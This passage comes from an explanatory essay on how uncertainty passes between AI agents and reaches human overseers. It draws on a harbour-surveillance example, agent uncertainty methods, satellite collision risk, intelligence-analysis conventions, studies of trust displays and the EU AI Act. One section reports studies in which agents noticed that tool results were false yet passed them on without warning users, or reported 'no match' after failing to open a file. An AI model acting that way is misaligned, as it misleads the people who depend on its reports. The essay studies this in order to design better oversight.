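To test what survives a handoff, Shi and colleagues had a small open model (Qwen, with 1.5 billion parameters) answer questions by searching the web, 20 times per question. If the 20 answers had many different meanings, the question counted as uncertain. A second component then had to tell uncertain questions from certain ones:

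| What the second component received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.62 | 70% |
| The answer and an uncertainty score | 0.67 | 77% |
| The answer and a written description of the doubts | 0.79 | 79% |
| The answer and the model's hidden states | 0.87 | 89% |

Hidden states, the numbers inside a model from which it computes its output, did best in this test. This doesn't show that scores are inherently poor. The test defined uncertainty by the entropy of the 20 answers, so passing on that entropy as the score would have given an AUROC of 1. The accuracies are also less impressive than they look, because about 79% of the questions were uncertain by the paper's strict definition. If the test used that definition, always guessing "uncertain" would have done as well as reading the written description.

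Shi and colleagues also compared several language models with and without an uncertainty signal from the previous step. They report that the signal reduced overconfidence in every model, but they give little detail about how they measured it, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

### How errors build up

*AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that a single mistaken assumption can shape an agent's later searches, plans and writing. Suppose each of the harbour's three agents is right 90% of the time when its input is correct, and always wrong when its input is wrong. The briefing is then right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With ten such agents, it would be right about 35% of the time. The last agent may still report 90%, which is accurate for its own step, but the officer will probably read it as the chance that the briefing is right.

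Recovery improves these figures. Let r be the chance that an agent with wrong input still produces a right output, perhaps because it checks another source. Then

pₙ = 0.9 × pₙ₋₁ + r × (1 − pₙ₋₁)

where pₙ is the chance that the output of step n is right. If r is 0.3, the briefing is right 80% of the time, and a very long chain settles at 75% instead of sinking towards zero.

The figure of 73% assumes that the agents' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose each agent is right on 90% of nights when tested alone with correct input. The chain is then right on 90% of nights if all three agents fail on the same nights, but on only 70% if no two ever fail on the same night. Shared errors, which are common among language models, can therefore make a chain more reliable than the simple product suggests. But they also lower r, because an agent that would have made the same mistake is unlikely to catch it.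 Because of these opposite effects, the harbour can't work out the chain's reliability from separate tests of its agents and has to run the whole chain on cases with known answers.

### SAUP: weighting the steps

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the uncertainty of all the steps into one number:

U = √[(1/N) × Σ (Wᵢ Uᵢ)²]

Here N is the number of steps, Uᵢ is the uncertainty of step i, calculated from the probabilities of the tokens the agent generated, and Wᵢ is the step's weight. Squaring gives a single very uncertain step more influence than it would have in an ordinary average. For three steps with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 and weights of 1, U is 0.36, while the ordinary average is 0.27. Doubling the middle step's weight raises U to 0.70.

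The weight goes up when the agent's work drifts away from the question, or when a tool's result fits poorly with the action that requested it. Software measures both as distances between pieces of text. Zhao and colleagues report AUROC improvements of up to 20% over earlier methods. The harbour could use U to decide which briefings to check first, but not to tell the officer how likely a briefing is to be wrong, because U isn't a probability.

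### UProp: a step's own uncertainty and what it inherits

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty of each decision into two parts:

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) + Σ I(yₜ ; yᵢ | yᵢ₊₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the task, yₜ is the decision at step t, H is entropy, and the sum covers all earlier steps i. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one decision reduces the uncertainty about another. The first term is the uncertainty that remains at step t once the earlier decisions are fixed, and the sum is the uncertainty that comes from those decisions.

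For example, suppose the last agent advises "no action" 90% of the time when it receives the name Karin, and advises sending the launch 90% of the time when it receives Marin. The agent's own uncertainty is 0.47 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. But which name it received was almost a coin toss, so the total uncertainty about the advice is close to 1 bit. The agent's 90% confidence does not reflect the remaining uncertainty of about 0.53 bits, which is inherited from the name.

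UProp runs the task ten times, draws ten decisions at each step, and estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much those decisions differ. It uses an estimate because an exact calculation would have to explore every possible series of decisions.

Duan and colleagues report that UProp raised AUROC by 2.3–11 percentage points over existing methods, averaged across five models. The gain over the best existing method was 2.3 points on operating-system tasks and 3.5 points on yes-or-no questions, while the 11-point gain was over the worst. A simpler method did better than UProp in two of the ten combinations of model and task. UProp's average AUROC on the yes-or-no questions was only 0.63. Inherited uncertainty does seem to matter, since leaving it out lowered AUROC by 4.4–6.7 points on the operating-system tasks.

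### AUQ: remembering doubts and acting on them

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) presents AUQ, a method in which an agent records its confidence and a reason for doubt with every action. Both stay in its memory, so later steps can take them into account. If the confidence is below a threshold (about 0.9 worked well), the agent reconsiders the action several times in light of the recorded reason. The software then adds up the confidence behind each proposed action, divides each total by the number of attempts, and picks the action with the highest result.

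In the harbour example, the first agent might enter "Karin" with a confidence of 0.6 and the reason "first letter missing". The agent then reconsiders three times. It twice proposes radioing the ship, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, and once keeps "Karin", with a confidence of 0.9. Radioing scores (0.8 + 0.7) ÷ 3 = 0.5 and "Karin" scores 0.9 ÷ 3 = 0.3, so the agent radios the ship.

On simulated household tasks, AUQ raised the success rate from 63.6% to 74.3%. Memory alone raised it only to 65.7%, so most of the benefit came from reconsidering. But memory alone reduced the expected calibration error of the agent's final confidence from 0.31 to 0.11, while memory and reconsidering together reduced it only to 0.17. One likely reason is that reconsidering can make an agent more confident in a wrong plan. Zhang and colleagues found that it often raised confidence more in tasks that failed than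 in tasks that succeeded.

### LProp: keeping the alternatives open

The newest of the four methods passes on a list of possible answers. In *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each answer on the list has a probability and a short summary of the model's hidden states. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises the probabilities:

wᵢ ∝ [(1 − α) × bᵢ + α × pᵢ] × exp(ρᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the inherited probability of answer i, pᵢ is its probability based on the new evidence, and α sets how much to rely on that evidence. The correction ρᵢ depends on the evidence and the hidden-state summary. The symbol ∝ means that the software rescales the results to add up to 1.

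Suppose α is 0 and a photograph shows the Marin's unusual mast, so the correction is 1.5 for the Marin and 0 for the Karin. The Marin's probability then rises from 49% to 81%. If the first agent had passed on only "Karin", the software could not have made this revision, because it would not have had the Marin as a candidate.

One test used BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The first agent read a third of the passage, and the second received the handoff and then the other two thirds. The results with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, were as follows:

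| Method | Right answers | AUROC | Tokens processed per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAUP | 76.3% | 0.59 | 1,633 |
| UProp | 78.7% | 0.56 | 4,489 |
| AUQ | 74.8% | 0.70 | 4,733 |
| LProp | 83.1% | 0.80 | 578 |

AUQ is a fairer comparison with LProp than SAUP or UProp is, because only AUQ was designed to revise answers. SAUP and UProp each got a single chance to reconsider, at the end. LProp also had an advantage over all three methods because its network had trained on 4,096 labelled BoolQ questions. To use LProp, the harbour would need a similar set of solved cases.

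In a related test on the same questions, LProp corrected 182 of the first agent's 291 wrong answers and made 51 of its 709 right answers wrong. It did much worse on questions with open-ended answers, where it corrected 21 of 267. One reason is that it can correct an answer only if the right one is already on the list. If the ship is neither the Karin nor the Marin, LProp can lower its confidence in both, but it can't supply the right name.

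### When a tool returns false data

UProp's derivation assumes that the same decisions always lead to the same observations. A spoofed AIS position fits this assumption. If all ten runs look up the tanker and get the same false position, UProp finds little disagreement and reports low uncertainty. Random errors that differed between runs would show up in the samples, but UProp would attribute them to the agent's decisions.

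The other methods don't solve this problem either:

- SAUP checks whether a result fits the request, and a false position for the right tanker fits as well as a true one.
- AUQ's developers list noise from the environment as a source of uncertainty. But AUQ relies on the agent's stated confidence, which often barely changes when inputs get worse.
- LProp comes closest because it weighs new evidence against old, and its tests on mathematics included derivations that could be wrong. None of its tests used deliberately falsified evidence, though, and a false AIS report could simply move the probability to the wrong ship.

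The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes that most methods help an agent decide whether to call a tool, but not how to handle errors in what the tool returns. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) observes that well-known agent frameworks and benchmarks treat a tool's response as an accurate account of what happened.

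False results can leave an agent worse off than having no tool. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions with a search tool that returned correct pages, misleading pages or nothing. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely the wording matched the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with correct pages, 22.3 with nothing and 4.7 with misleading pages. GPT-4o, a larger but now old model, fell from 52.7 with nothing to 2.8 with misleading pages.

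Qwen could recover when the bad data stopped. It scored 39.1 when its early search results were misleading but later ones could be correct. A brief fault in the harbour's AIS receiver might therefore do little harm to the final briefing, but a spoofer who keeps transmitting could do a lot.

### Agents that notice a problem and don't report it

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the results that 14 models received from three kinds of tool. They measured how often the false content ended up in the final answer, and how often this happened on questions that the model could answer correctly without the tool:

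| Tool | False content in the answer | Same, where the model knew the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another agent that summarises documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Program that runs calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

These alterations were plausible, such as a former German chancellor's name instead of the current one's. But even when the search results contained an unrelated value, such as "11" as the chancellor's name, the models repeated it 12.6% of the time. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, still repeated plausible false search results about half the time.

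The models warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that contained false content from searches or calculations. One model, Muse Glimmer, gave most of those warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%.

Many of the models had noticed that something was wrong. Two Qwen models write out their full reasoning before they answer. When they passed on a false calculation, they mentioned a conflict in that reasoning in 88–96% of cases and included the correct value in 64–73%. In the harbour, the records agent might work out that a ship can't have covered 40 miles in an hour and still pass on the position that implies it did. Its doubt would be recorded only in its reasoning, which neither the next agent nor the officer receives.

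An agent might also leave out an obstacle that blocked its work. If the harbour's records agent can't open the customs watch list and reports "no match found", the briefing agent can't tell whether the search was completed. The software that runs the tools detects that the file failed to open, so it could attach that fact to the result instead of relying on the agent to mention it.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, telling six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced the use of false search results from 75.4% to 70.0% and of false calculations from 40.2% to 30.4%. Accuracy with correct results hardly changed. Telling the models to compare results with what they already knew worked better for searches, reducing the use of false results to 67.6%, but it lowered accuracy with correct search results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

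### What to pass on with the answer

The harbour could attach several kinds of information to each handoff:

| Passed on with the answer | Cost | Can the officer read it? | Resistance to tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Low, unless it requires repeated runs | Yes, but it gives no reason | Weak: altered input can change it |
| Written caveat | A sentence or two per step | Yes | Weak: altered input can change it or plant misleading text |
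| List of alternatives | A few words per alternative, plus the work of checking each | Yes | Weak to moderate: an attacker has to discredit the true answer or keep it off the list |
| Hidden states | Few tokens, but training and access to the model's internals | No | Weak: altered input can change them, and nobody can see it |
| Provenance label | Low once software assigns it | Yes | Good if the sender of the data can't change it |

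Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of three models, and the classifiers could tell false calculation results from correct ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.99. But nobody was trying to fool those classifiers, and similar ones failed badly under the attacks on vision-language models.

Text may capture most of the benefit of passing on hidden states. In a test of versions of LProp on 1,000 BoolQ questions, the first agent had 709 right answers. After the new evidence, the total was 781 when the handoff contained only probabilities, 825 with a summary of the first agent's evidence of up to 128 tokens, and 840 with hidden states. On three other sets of questions, the total with the summary was within nine of the total with hidden states. A harbour would probably do better with text, since the officer can read it and it works between models from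 different companies.

In the example of the two boats, the list of alternatives is the most useful addition. If the form has room for "Karin 51%, Marin 49%, first letter missing", the records agent can look up both boats with one more search and will find the watch-list entry. A score of 51% alone would show that the name was doubtful, but not which other boat to look up.

A list of alternatives doesn't help if every agent believes the same false report. For that, the harbour needs provenance labels, which record where data came from and how far to trust it. An Admiralty grade is one example. The evidence that language models use such labels well is discouraging. Yang and colleagues added labels to false search results and told six models to consider them:

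| Label on the false result | How often models used it |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Source: Wikipedia | 72.4% |
| Source: X | 71.1% |
| Reliability: high | 74.9% |
| Reliability: low | 70.3% |

Changing the reliability label from high to low reduced the use of false results by less than five percentage points. The models still repeated about 70% of the results that carried an explicit warning. Numerical labels did no better, with rates of 73.7% for a reliability of 0.95 and 71.5% for 0.10.

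The harbour should therefore have ordinary software act on the labels. For example, if a ship's position comes only from unconfirmed AIS data, a program could stop any briefing that says "no action needed" and request a radar check. The program should assign the label when the data arrives and store it separately from the text. Otherwise a smuggler could write "reliability: high" into a message, and an agent might copy it.

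The label also has to carry over when an agent combines several sources into one sentence. A cautious rule gives the sentence the lowest label of anything the agent read. After a few steps, though, almost every sentence would have the lowest label, and the program would stop nearly every briefing. The harbour could avoid this by having agents list the sources for each claim, but then the program would depend on the agents to list them correctly. A compromise is to keep the few facts that matter most, such as position and identity, in separate fields that software copies unchanged, along with their labels, from step to step.

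## What to show the overseer

Even a correctly computed probability can mislead an overseer. In satellite collision warnings, worse tracking data can lower the computed probability of a collision, so a low number may mean either that the satellites are safe or that their positions are poorly known. Reporting data quality separately lets the overseer tell these cases apart. But experiments on confidence displays suggest that the extra information improves decisions mainly when the overseer can act on it.

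### How worse data lowers the computed risk

Two satellites usually pass each other in a fraction of a second, so operators need to consider only the plane at right angles to their relative motion. Suppose tracking puts them exactly on a collision course, with an estimated miss distance of zero. The position error is Gaussian with the same standard deviation S in both directions. The density of the true miss distance r is then (r/S²) exp(−r²/2S²). The satellites collide if r is less than R, their combined radius, so we integrate from 0 to R:

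P = 1 − exp(−R²/2S²)

With R = 10 m, the collision probability is 39% when the error S is 10 m and 0.12% when S is 200 m. The estimate is a direct hit in both cases, and the only difference is that the tracking is worse in the second. Engineers call this probability dilution.

An estimate of a direct hit gives the highest collision probability, so P is the most that data of that quality can produce. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) points out that poor data can therefore keep the probability below a warning threshold even if the satellites are about to collide. At the time, NASA treated an encounter as high risk when its probability exceeded 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.044%. No encounter can reach that threshold once S is more than about 34 times R. For a combined radius of 10 m, the limit is about 340 m, and errors of hundreds of metres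 are normal.

Warnings also fail below that limit. If the satellites really are on a collision course, tracking errors will usually make the estimated miss distance d larger than zero. This multiplies the computed probability by about exp(−d²/2S²) when R is small compared with S. For a true direct hit, that factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the chance of a warning is about 1 − T/P, where T is the threshold. With a combined radius of 10 m:

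| Position error S | Highest possible probability | Chance of a warning, threshold 0.044% | Chance of a warning, threshold 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.50% | 91% | 98% |
| 200 m | 0.12% | 65% | 92% |
| 400 m | 0.03% | 0 | 68% |
| 800 m | 0.008% | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold helps, but the chance of missing a collision still depends on the data, so no single threshold gives a fixed level of safety.

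The problem is milder for ships, because they cross on a flat surface and can miss each other only to either side. Suppose a tanker and a ferry collide if their centres pass within 50 m of each other, and the harbour's software predicts a direct collision course. The probability of a collision is 68% if the error in the predicted miss distance is 50 m, but only 4% if it is 1,000 m. An alarm set at 5% would not sound in the second case.

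Balch and colleagues explain why this seems absurd by comparing it with a case where it isn't. If a faulty thruster pushes a satellite in a random direction, a collision course probably becomes a miss, and a stronger push makes a miss more likely. The push makes the satellite's path more variable, whereas poor tracking data makes only the estimate of that path more variable and leaves the satellite on its course.

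### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues prove that something similar can happen with almost any probability distribution for a continuous unknown quantity, such as a position. For any level of belief short of certainty, say 99%, and any frequency short of always, say 99 times in 100, there is at least one false statement about the quantity that will receive at least that much belief at least that often.

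The proof uses a circle around a ship's true position, so small that for nearly any set of data the method assigns less than 1% of the probability to the area inside it. The method therefore almost always gives more than 99% belief to the statement "the ship is outside the circle", which is false because the circle surrounds the ship's true position.

Most such statements are about tiny circles of no practical interest, so the theorem doesn't make all probabilities misleading. Balch and colleagues acknowledge that each use has to be checked to see whether the theorem matters. It matters for satellites because "no collision" covers everything outside a circle a few metres across. "The tanker will miss this rock" has the same form. "The tanker is north of the breakwater" has a different form, and its probability moves towards 50% as the data get worse, which makes the ignorance visible.

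In *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, Martin (2019) attributes the problem to the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite must add up to 1. When vague data lower the probability of "collision", the probability of "no collision" therefore rises by the same amount.

### Belief, plausibility and overlapping regions

The alternative is to use two numbers that don't have to add up this way. Belief in a statement measures how much the evidence supports it. Plausibility measures how little the evidence counts against it, and equals 1 minus the belief in the opposite statement. With ordinary probabilities, belief and plausibility are always equal.

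A simple way to assign belief and plausibility is to draw a confidence region around the estimated position, using a method that captures the true position 99% of the time. If the whole region lies outside the collision zone, belief in a miss is 0.99 and the plausibility of a collision is 0.01. If the region is partly inside the zone, the data don't settle whether there will be a collision, so both outcomes have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. Worse data enlarge the region, and a larger region can't create belief in a miss.

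Balch and colleagues therefore recommend acting whenever the two satellites' uncertainty regions overlap, after allowing for the satellites' size. With regions that extend four standard deviations, this rule would miss at most 0.23% of real collision courses, provided the errors are Gaussian, average zero and are as large as reported. An overlap means only that a collision is possible, so an operator with several days left would normally gather more tracking data before moving the satellite.

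Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, propose a p-value instead. It is the chance of getting an estimate at least as far from a hit as the present one if the satellites really were going to collide. A small p-value is therefore evidence of safety. For an estimated miss of 100 m and a combined radius of 10 m, the two measures compare as follows:

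| Position error S | Computed collision probability | P-value for a direct hit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.00009% | 0.0004% |
| 70 m | 0.37% | 36% |
| 1,000 m | 0.005% | 99.5% |

The collision probability rises and then falls as the data get worse, while the p-value only rises. But an overseer could easily misread a p-value of 99.5% as a 99.5% chance of a collision, when it means that the data give no reason to rule one out.

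Carpenter and colleagues tested both measures on 19,317 recorded encounters, altering each to produce one collision and one miss. The measures did about equally well when the misses were wide. When the misses were close, the p-value detected more collisions at the same rate of false alarms. Half of the test cases were collisions, but real collisions are extremely rare, and the researchers expect more false alarms in practice.

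### In defence of the probability

False alarms are the main objection to these remedies. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, counted how often different rules would have called for action, using NASA's warnings from October 2018 to December 2023. One day before closest approach, the yearly numbers per satellite were:

| Reason to act | Orbits at 600–800 km | Orbits at 350–500 km |
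|---|---|---|
| Probability above 0.01% | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| Probability below 0.01%, but better data could raise it above | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Uncertainty region (three standard deviations) reaches the collision zone | 78 | 247 |

Almost none of these encounters would have ended in a collision, so the overlap rule would make a satellite dodge more than once a week for very little benefit. Every manoeuvre uses fuel and interrupts the satellite's work.

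Hejduk and Snow also note that about 92% of the objects in low orbit that could destroy a satellite are too small to track. They argue that since operators already accept that risk, a vague warning shouldn't force a manoeuvre either. NASA's working assumption is that satellites will miss unless there is good evidence otherwise. This is a fair argument about how much effort to spend on tracked objects, but it doesn't make a diluted probability any more informative.

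*Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, by Hejduk, Snow and Newman, uses the example of two cars in a large car park. If one is known to be at the north end and the other at the south end, they aren't side by side. If nobody knows where either is, they are probably not side by side, but only because the car park is large. The paper labels a low collision probability "Safe" when the data are good and "No Conclusion" when the data are poor, but recommends not manoeuvring in either case.

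Adding explicit costs shows when the difference matters. Suppose a manoeuvre costs £20,000 and a collision £200 million, so manoeuvring is worthwhile above a collision probability of 0.01%. The first and last cases in the table of p-values both fall below this threshold. The expected loss from staying put is about £170 in the first case, where the error is 20 m, and £10,000 in the last, where it is 1,000 m. Perfect tracking would let the operator move only if the satellites were really going to collide. That would be worth at most £170 in the first case but almost £10,000 in the last.

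A defender of probability can therefore answer much of the criticism by adding "get better data" to the list of possible actions. To judge the value of that action, the operator needs to know how good the current data are and how much they could improve. The collision probability alone doesn't show either.

The probability must also be roughly right on average for such sums to work. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, show that the standard calculation starts by assuming equal probability for equal areas of the plane of possible miss distances and directions. That may be reasonable for someone who knows nothing else, but it needn't match how often each kind of miss occurs. Combining the probabilities of all the Hubble Space Telescope's encounters from 2021 to 2024 gives about 1.2%, but Morris and colleagues warn against reading this as 12 collisions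 in every 1,000 repetitions of those years.

### What satellite operators do now

Operators still mainly use the probability. NASA's collision avoidance handbook (2026) recommends a manoeuvre when the probability exceeds 0.01%, or when the estimated miss distance is smaller than the combined radius. With this stricter threshold, the uncertainty beyond which no encounter can trigger a probability warning rises from 34 to about 71 times the combined radius.

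The handbook also requires a separate check on whether the data are good enough to act on. For example, a prediction usually fails this check if it extends further ahead than the span of tracking data behind it. Acting on such data could turn a miss into a collision. The check provides a second statement about data quality, but it can only stop an unjustified manoeuvre. It doesn't raise a warning when a low probability comes from poor data.

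A maximum probability fills that gap. Software keeps the estimated miss distance fixed, shrinks the assumed error and records the highest probability that results. In the example with a 100 m miss and a 1,000 m error, the probability is 0.005% and the maximum is about 0.37%. Satcat, a service for satellite operators, uses this method and treats an encounter as serious if the maximum exceeds the threshold. Calling the encounter serious may be too strong, since the maximum shows only what better data might reveal. The maximum also isn't a true upper limit, because new data usually change the estimated miss distance too.

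The method helps operators decide which poor data deserve attention. In the 600–800 km orbits, each satellite had about 43 diluted encounters a year, counted one day before closest approach. The maximum probability could have changed the decision in only one of them. An operator who wants a manageable number of alerts could ask for more tracking only in that case.

### Two statements instead of one

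The harbour's software could likewise give the duty officer either one probability meant to account for everything, or a likelihood and a separate statement about the quality of the data. A single number is enough for a program that applies a fixed rule, but the officer needs the likelihood and the statement separately to decide whether to order a searchlight, call the ship or wait for another radar sweep.

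US intelligence agencies have used two statements for years. Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, sets the standards for their written analysis. It requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, and to explain the uncertainty in their main judgements. For the likelihood of an event, it provides seven steps with two sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
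|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes the basis for the judgement, including the amount and quality of the evidence and how well the analyst understands the subject. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread.

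A harbour briefing in this style might read: "The inbound vessel is probably a fishing boat (55–80%). Confidence in this judgement is low, because the camera frame was almost black and the AIS message is unconfirmed. A searchlight could settle the question in about a minute." The last sentence may be the most useful, and it too follows the directive, which asks analysts to say what would change the uncertainty.

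Words alone don't reliably convey likelihood. In an online experiment with 924 people, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) compared ways of presenting the ICD 203 terms. When readers saw only the words, their interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. This rose to 66% when the range appeared in brackets after the term. Putting the ranges in a separate table or a pop-up note didn't help substantially, probably because few readers opened them.

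ICD 203 has no comparable scale for confidence, and "low confidence" can mean several things. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser (2018) separate three: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people could disagree, and how much the judgement might change with new information. In their survey experiments, each of these affected national security professionals' decisions differently. In the harbour example, reporting the third would help the overseer distinguish a dark frame that a searchlight can fix from a fog bank that will last all night.

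### Do confidence displays improve decisions?

Showing a confidence score often changes how much people trust a system without improving their decisions. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether someone's income was above $50,000, with help from a model. Those who saw the model's confidence for each case relied on the model more when its confidence was high, as they should, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. The researchers suggest that people also need knowledge the model lacks, or they can't correct it when its confidence is low.

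Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) found a similar pattern when they combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to this.

Two older simulator studies had better results. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) gave 30 pilots an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half of them saw a continuously updated display of the aid's confidence, while the others knew only its overall reliability. The pilots who saw the display had fewer stalls caused by ice and more often reversed a wrong response.

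Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested 59 drivers in a simulated self-driving car in snow. One group saw a continuous indicator of how well the car could cope with the conditions. These drivers trusted the car less and spent more time looking away from the road, yet took over faster when they had to. They seem to have used the indicator to judge when to pay attention.

Unlike the participants in the income test, the pilots and drivers in these studies had evidence of their own and something else they could do, and their display changed with the conditions. A duty officer with a radar screen and a searchlight is in a similar position, but an officer who can only look at the same black frame is not. Simulator results don't prove that a harbour display would work, so the authority should test its own display on staff with some of the sensors degraded.

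The score must also be accurate. Jingshu Li and colleagues found that people have trouble noticing when an AI's confidence is too high or too low, and that miscalibrated confidence made their decisions worse. Telling them about the miscalibration helped them notice it, but they then relied on the AI too little, and their decisions were no better overall. This is a serious problem for models whose confidence stays near 0.9 in the dark.

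Li and colleagues also reported in 2025 that people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the AI's confidence, and that the shift could persist after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were right or wrong weakened the shift. An officer rarely learns whether a ship left alone was carrying contraband, so the harbour would have to supply such feedback in training exercises. Asking the officer for a judgement before showing the model's confidence might also help.

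### How wording and length mislead

Language models usually present their answers in fluent prose, and readers judge reliability from the style. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants overestimated how likely the answers were to be right. Their estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did.

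The researchers then varied the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident but no better at judging whether the answer was right. Phrases that expressed doubt made them less confident. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated, and they could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones.

Matching the software's wording to its internal confidence would help the harbour only while that confidence is informative. It was barely informative for Ferdous's darkest photographs, so the software would have used confident phrases for answers that were usually wrong. For poor inputs, the wording should depend on a separate measurement, such as brightness. Giving briefings a fixed length would remove the other false cue.

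Whether the AI expresses doubt in the first person also matters. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

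In an experiment with 156 people, Zhengtao Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a medium level of expressed uncertainty led to better performance and more trust than a high or low level. When every sentence includes a hedge, the reader can't tell which doubts matter. "The camera frame was almost black" is more useful than a general warning that the AI can make mistakes, because the officer can check it.

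### What frequent warnings do

When a danger is rare, even a good detector gives mostly false warnings. Suppose one inbound vessel in 1,000 is smuggling, and the system flags 95% of smugglers and 5% of other vessels. Only about one warning in 54 is then correct, so an officer has good reason to respond slowly.

Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to computer reminders. For each additional reminder during a patient's visit, the likelihood that the clinician accepted one fell by 30%. It also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. The study was observational, so busier or more complicated visits may explain part of the drop.

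False alarms don't always have this effect. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 warnings of possible collisions at US air traffic control centres, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alarms left more warnings unanswered, but showed no sign of ignoring real ones or reacting later. They could see the traffic for themselves and often dealt with a conflict before the warning came, whereas a pilot in cloud can't easily check whether a terrain warning is false.

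Giving the probability with a warning can improve people's decisions more than modestly reducing false alarms. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. Slightly fewer false alarms had no significant effect on how often they followed the advice or how well they decided. Adding the probability of freezing led them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

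For the harbour, this favours a quiet, permanent display of input quality next to each source, such as "camera: too dark since 21:40". The system should interrupt the officer only when poor data could change the decision, as with the maximum probability for satellites. A black camera frame needs no alarm if the radar and AIS both show a tug that the officer expects, but it needs one if the camera was the only evidence that an unknown boat was harmless.

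### What EU law requires

Articles 13–15 of the European Union's AI Act are relevant to what an overseer should be shown. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines partly by a list of uses, including some in policing, employment and education.

**Article 13** requires providers to make a system transparent enough that deployers, the organisations that use it, can interpret its output. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also include specifications for the input data.

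Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to errors, faults and, where appropriate, inputs altered to cause mistakes. In the instructions, providers must declare the accuracy levels and the measures they used.

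The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for most listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Providers should therefore take the dates from the Act's current consolidated text, not from older summaries.

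None of the three articles explicitly requires a confidence score with each answer or a report on the quality of tonight's input. A provider could describe the effect of darkness in a manual that the duty officer may never read. The duty to let people notice anomalies is a better basis for requiring a live display, but the Act leaves the details to technical standards. The Act may not cover the harbour's classifier, since its entry on critical infrastructure lists road traffic but not shipping.

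*The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova, 2024) argues that deployed models should be required to include uncertainty estimates, because these would help with transparency, accuracy and human oversight. It also points out that the EU AI Act could discourage developers from improving those estimates. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ is below that threshold, but an ensemble of five such models, built to give better uncertainty estimates, would take 1.5 × 10²⁵. If regulators count the ensemble as one model, its developer would take on the extra duties despite choosing the safer design.

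Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova expect a confidence threshold to separate right answers from wrong ones, but thresholds often fail to do this when inputs are poor. The harbour classifier already reports 0.88 confidence on its black frame, so a rule requiring only a score would change nothing for the officer. A more useful rule would require providers to test the score on degraded inputs and to show the overseer when the current input is outside the tested range.
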